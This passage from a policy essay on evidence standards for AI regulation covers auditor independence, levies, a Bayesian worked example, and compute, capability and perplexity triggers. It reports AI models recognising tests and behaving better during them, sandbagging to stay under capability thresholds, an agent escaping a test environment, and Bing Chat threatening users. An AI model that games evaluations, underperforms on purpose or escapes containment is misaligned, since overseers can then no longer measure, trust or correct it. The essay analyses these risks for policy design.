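These are good replies to the claim that philanthropists distort results, because other researchers can repeat a questionable test. They are weaker replies to the claim that philanthropists influence which subjects get studied. If nobody funds a study, there is no result to check, and the gap may go unnoticed.

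### Which safeguards work?

Funders and researchers use several safeguards, but each addresses only part of the problem:

| Safeguard | Effect on company influence | Effect on philanthropists' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient donates its shares in AI companies | Gives Coefficient less reason to favour those companies | Does not affect which subjects it funds |
| Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | Removes the financial tie, though its grantees may still need access to models | None, although Astralis has more than a dozen donors and none dominates |
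| Experts declare their interests | Lets readers allow for possible bias | The same, if experts also have to declare grants from foundations |
| Several donors pool their money | Weak if companies are among the donors | Useful if the fund could survive losing any one donor |
| Researchers can publish without the funder's approval | Makes it harder to suppress a result | The same, but the funder can still refuse to renew the grant |

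Coefficient's policy most directly addresses the concern about financial interests. The Against Malaria Foundation, which receives the shares, reports that these investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy covers companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, so it may not apply to shares that a donor bought personally.

Astralis has a stricter rule on donations, but if every funder refused the new fortunes from AI companies, research would depend even more on the existing philanthropists. A fund could instead accept the money on condition that donors have no say over grants and that it publishes how much each one gave. The Alignment Project does not publish these amounts.

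Declaring conflicts of interest takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove them. The EU's Scientific Panel goes further by barring members from working for AI providers during their terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the company's rules for its four outside evaluators. Such periods are useful because an evaluator who hopes to work for a company soon may hesitate to criticise it.

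### Possible remedies

#### Auditors licensed by government

Under the draft Great American AI Act, companies would pay for their own audits, and the government would pay CAISSI to license and inspect the auditors. The centre would have to fund this and its other work from the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed.

A licence could exclude incompetent auditors, but the developer would still choose among the rest. Financial auditing shows the danger. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect audit firms, but companies still select and pay their own auditors. The licensing body would also need to be independent, and CAISSI now reports informally to the White House.

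#### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers that chose to take part would fund the system through fees. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, want private auditors to do the work partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

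An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone may have had a smaller effect. Measuring pollution is also much simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe, so dishonest auditors are easier to catch.

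The cost need not be high. A team of six working for four months, like Apollo's at OpenAI, does two person-years of work. If its members each earned $300,000 a year and overheads doubled the cost, the audit would cost $1.2 million. Auditing eight companies twice a year would cost about $19 million annually, plus the cost of running the clearinghouse.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that participation is voluntary. A company with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its auditor could leave. The field also has few qualified evaluators, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to, so a clearinghouse might struggle to find one without conflicts of interest.

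#### Levies on developers

A compulsory levy would prevent companies from avoiding the cost by opting out. New York will charge large developers for its new AI office from 2027. The necessary rate depends on the revenue that the levy covers:

levy rate = annual budget ÷ total revenue covered

A government could raise $100 million a year with a 0.1% levy on the revenue of companies that together take in $100 billion a year. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000.

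Levies can create a different kind of dependence. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees. Critics worry that this gives companies too much say over how the agency works. Legislators could reduce the risk by setting a levy's rate for a long period and keeping companies out of decisions about how to spend the money. They could also reserve part of the money for outside research, which would make the field less dependent on philanthropists.

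#### Legal protection for outside testers

Legislators could stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Cybersecurity has a partial precedent. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, though companies can still sue.

This would cost the government very little. Companies would have to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers, which they could do by registering testers in advance and requiring them to report dangerous flaws privately first. An independent body should run the register, because companies could exclude their critics if they controlled it.

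Legal protection would mostly help people who test public products, but it would not give them access to internal records or unreleased models. A levy and neutral assignment of auditors would do more to make full audits independent, but the auditors would also need a legal right to the relevant records. Otherwise the company could still decide what they saw.

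## How much evidence should regulators wait for?

The amount of evidence regulators need depends on what they plan to do with it. Weak evidence can justify a duty to report incidents, because reports cost companies little and a legislature can repeal the duty later. Regulators need better evidence to keep a model off the market, because doing so can deprive people of a useful product.

Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is hard because acting too early and acting too late can both have lasting effects. A legislature that acts too early may leave companies paying for an outdated test for years, while officials who wait until a model has caused serious harm may be unable to undo it.

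### The case for strong evidence

In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including all three leaders of California's working group, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal Science. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. An earlier version from 2024 said more about the standard of proof, arguing that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

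The strongest argument for this standard is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a criminal could find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting the model would inconvenience its other users without making anyone safer. AISI's study of virus instructions was useful because it measured this kind of difference.

In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress made a similar argument against California's SB 1047, writing to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The evidence became stronger after Newsom vetoed the bill. AISI published its virus study about 15 months after the veto, and in April 2026 it reported the first complete attack on its simulated network. Neither result shows that a model has caused mass casualties, so someone who insisted on evidence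 of actual harm could still have made Lofgren's argument.

### The case against a high standard of proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Mila, replied to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it can prevent governments from collecting any.

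They give several reasons why the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead them too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth.

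A more recent case supports the point about disclosure. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the public report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But a legislator who wanted to see the evidence before acting could not have done so.

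Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the argument about marginal risk.

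Their best argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register a model or document its risks. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require documentation immediately, because documentation reduces the uncertainty.

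The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2024 article called for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and the Science article argues that policy should produce evidence. The remaining dispute is mainly about substantive rules and about duties that fall between substantive and process rules. For example, a compulsory outside assessment, which looks like process regulation, can work like a temporary ban if a company cannot release its model until the assessor has finished.

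### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence has to be before a regulator restricts a model. The numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- 5% of new models are dangerous;
- a test catches 80% of the dangerous models;
- the test wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

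40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Most flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly good, because dangerous models are rare.

Whether 30% is enough depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose missing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as restricting a safe one. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected harm of 10*p* and restricting it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Restriction is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). The regulator should restrict the flagged models and release the rest, which have only about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

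A regulator that insisted on a probability above 50% would never restrict a model on the basis of this test. That standard makes sense only if a needless restriction is as bad as a missed danger. A standard of 95% implies that a needless restriction is 19 times as bad. People who ask for near-certainty before any restriction rarely defend that ratio.

Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. Suppose the regulator gives flagged models a second, independent test of the same quality and restricts only those that fail both. Needless restrictions fall from 95 to about 10, but missed dangers rise from 10 to 18. If a needless restriction counts as one unit of harm and a missed danger as ten, total harm falls only from 195 to about 190. Harm from the models during the wait for the second test could easily outweigh this reduction.

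#### If models behave differently under test

Some models recognise tests and behave better during them. In the example, this would lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches:

| Dangerous models caught | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Total cost if the regulator restricts flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1.2% | 195 |
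| 40% | 17% | 3.4% | 395 |
| 20% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 495 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 545 |

Releasing every model without a test would lead to a loss of 500, so a test that catches only 20% of dangerous models is almost useless. A test that catches 10% flags dangerous and safe models equally often, and the regulator would do better to ignore it.

The regulator may not know which row applies, because a dangerous model that behaves well in the test looks the same as a safe one. If few models are flagged, the industry could have become safer, or the models could have become better at recognising tests. Evidence from outside the test, such as monitoring logs and incident reports, can help distinguish these explanations.

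#### Making missed dangers less costly

Governments can also make society more resilient, so that a dangerous model does less damage. In the worked example, if better cybersecurity cut the harm from missing a dangerous model from ten times the harm from a needless restriction to twice, the regulator would restrict a model only if its probability of being dangerous was above 33%. A flagged model, with a 30% probability, could then stay on the market.

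The argument for resilience is strong for cyber risks, because better defences also stop attacks that do not involve AI. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Resilience also takes time to build, so it cannot replace restrictions on a model that is already dangerous.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Regulators can avoid some arguments by deciding beforehand what evidence will lead to action. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy called for a blueprint of this kind, matching policy responses to different conditions. Applying a fixed trigger is quicker than holding a new debate about each model, and the trigger is easier to agree on before a particular company has billions of dollars at stake. But it needs to stay closely linked to danger as AI changes, and companies must not be able to avoid it easily.

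#### Compute thresholds

The EU and California both decide which models need closer attention by how much computing power was used to train them. Officials can estimate this amount before anyone has tested the model.

The link between the computing power used to train a model and the model's danger varies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws were based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Companies were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that an extra unit of computing power can improve a model by different amounts depending on the training method.

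Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process regulation. They argue that if a threshold is too low, some companies have to fill in forms unnecessarily, which is a negligible burden compared with the risk of governments not knowing which frontier models exist. This argument would not justify using the same threshold to ban models.

#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, some developers name capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge to make and use biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes one test in which researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

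A trigger based on capability is closer to the danger than one based on computing power, and it measures marginal risk directly. But the studies it requires are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Models that detect they are being tested could also stay below the threshold by performing badly on purpose. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models to test and capability to decide which ones to restrict.

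#### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a third kind of trigger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published measurements of the company's pretraining progress and argued for perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. For each token in a text, researchers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), and

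perplexity = e^loss

If a text has two tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed between four equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that companies need shared limits because a cautious company can fall behind without them. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

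Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the principle, but it fairly describes a proposal without a number.

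One clear advantage of perplexity over computing power is that it reflects improvements from more efficient training methods. These methods let researchers build a better model without using more computing power, so a compute threshold misses the improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who made this argument in a personal comment.

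#### Anthropic's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan also raised three objections, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out with examples.

1. Perplexity misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.
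2. Companies could cheat. They could change the training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

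OpenAI's history supports the first objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, its pretraining scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became much more capable. Pretraining began to improve rapidly again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI measured this on a small amount of text, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model built never to produce the letter Z would give that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, although it could still be very capable. They note that subtler tricks would be harder to spot. They think technical auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain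 the model briefly to reveal hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company waiting at the limit could go on discovering better training methods without using them, then improve its models very quickly once the limit rose. They still support the proposal, because it would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later, but they would prefer it to restrict research on new training methods as well.

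Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside loss:

- the model's overall capability after all its training;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Pachocki had already proposed "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, so the two companies disagree less than the word "objections" implies. But both would have to obey the limit, so neither is a neutral judge of where it should be. Perplexity would work better as a trigger for extra testing than as the only condition for stopping a model, because a mistaken trigger would then do much less harm.

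### How drug and vehicle regulators get their evidence

Drug and vehicle regulators also have to make decisions before they know every danger, and they place the burden of proof differently.

| | Evidence before sale | Who has to prove what | Evidence after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the US | The company's laboratory studies and trials on people | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The company reports serious side effects and may have to run more trials |
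| New cars in the US | The manufacturer's own tests | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, but the regulator must prove a safety defect to force a recall | The manufacturer reports deaths and injuries, and the regulator investigates |
| New cars in the EU | Tests for a national approval authority | The manufacturer must show that the model meets the rules before selling it | Authorities check cars on the market and can order recalls |
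| Frontier models in the EU | The developer's own evaluations | The developer must assess and reduce risks but needs no approval, and the Commission must justify a restriction | The developer reports serious incidents, and the Commission can test the model |

The United States began requiring proof of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Drug companies pay for the trials and can't sell a drug until they have the evidence. American cars usually stay on sale when evidence is lacking. The EU's rules for frontier models are closer to the American system for cars.

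The worked example helps explain the difference. If restriction is justified when more than 9% of new models are dangerous, a regulator with no other information should allow a model when the share is 5%. When the share is 15%, the regulator should hold back every model until its developer provides good evidence of safety. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so it makes sense to ask the company for proof. Most new cars, by contrast, are safe, and manufacturers can usually repair a defect after a recall.

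Nobody knows the equivalent figure for frontier models. It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. The case for requiring proof of safety is therefore stronger before a developer releases the weights of a very capable model than before it offers the same model through its own website.

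Drug regulators sometimes act before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect measure, such as a tumour shrinking, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. An AI regulator could similarly allow a limited release, with monitoring, while tests continued. The company would need a strong incentive to finish the tests, since some drug companies have taken years to complete theirs.

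Vehicle regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured two of the company's models on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and the EU introduced road tests for new models two years later. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, while an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. But in both cases regulators need evidence from ordinary use as well as the laboratory.

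### Rules that generate evidence

Some rules, such as California's and New York's incident-reporting requirements, produce new evidence, whereas a recall or a ban responds to evidence that somebody already has. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of how developers would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while Britain and the US federal government each had only one, a government AI institute.

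These duties can also change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because someone could use the documents to sue them. If the law requires a written risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a court can compare its precautions with those of its competitors. Companies may respond with long, bland documents that are of little use to regulators, so someone has to check them.

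Companies can publish such evidence voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that the first two subjects deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The figures would be more useful if the law required every large developer to report them in the same way and to keep reporting them when the results were embarrassing.

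Each kind of report would replace a guess in the worked example with an estimate. Registration shows how many models there are. Incident reports show how many models passed the test but later proved dangerous, and outside assessments can show how often it flags safe ones. The results could justify looser rules as well as stricter ones. If they suggested that only 1% of new models were dangerous, a flagged model would have about a 7% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 9% needed to justify restricting it.
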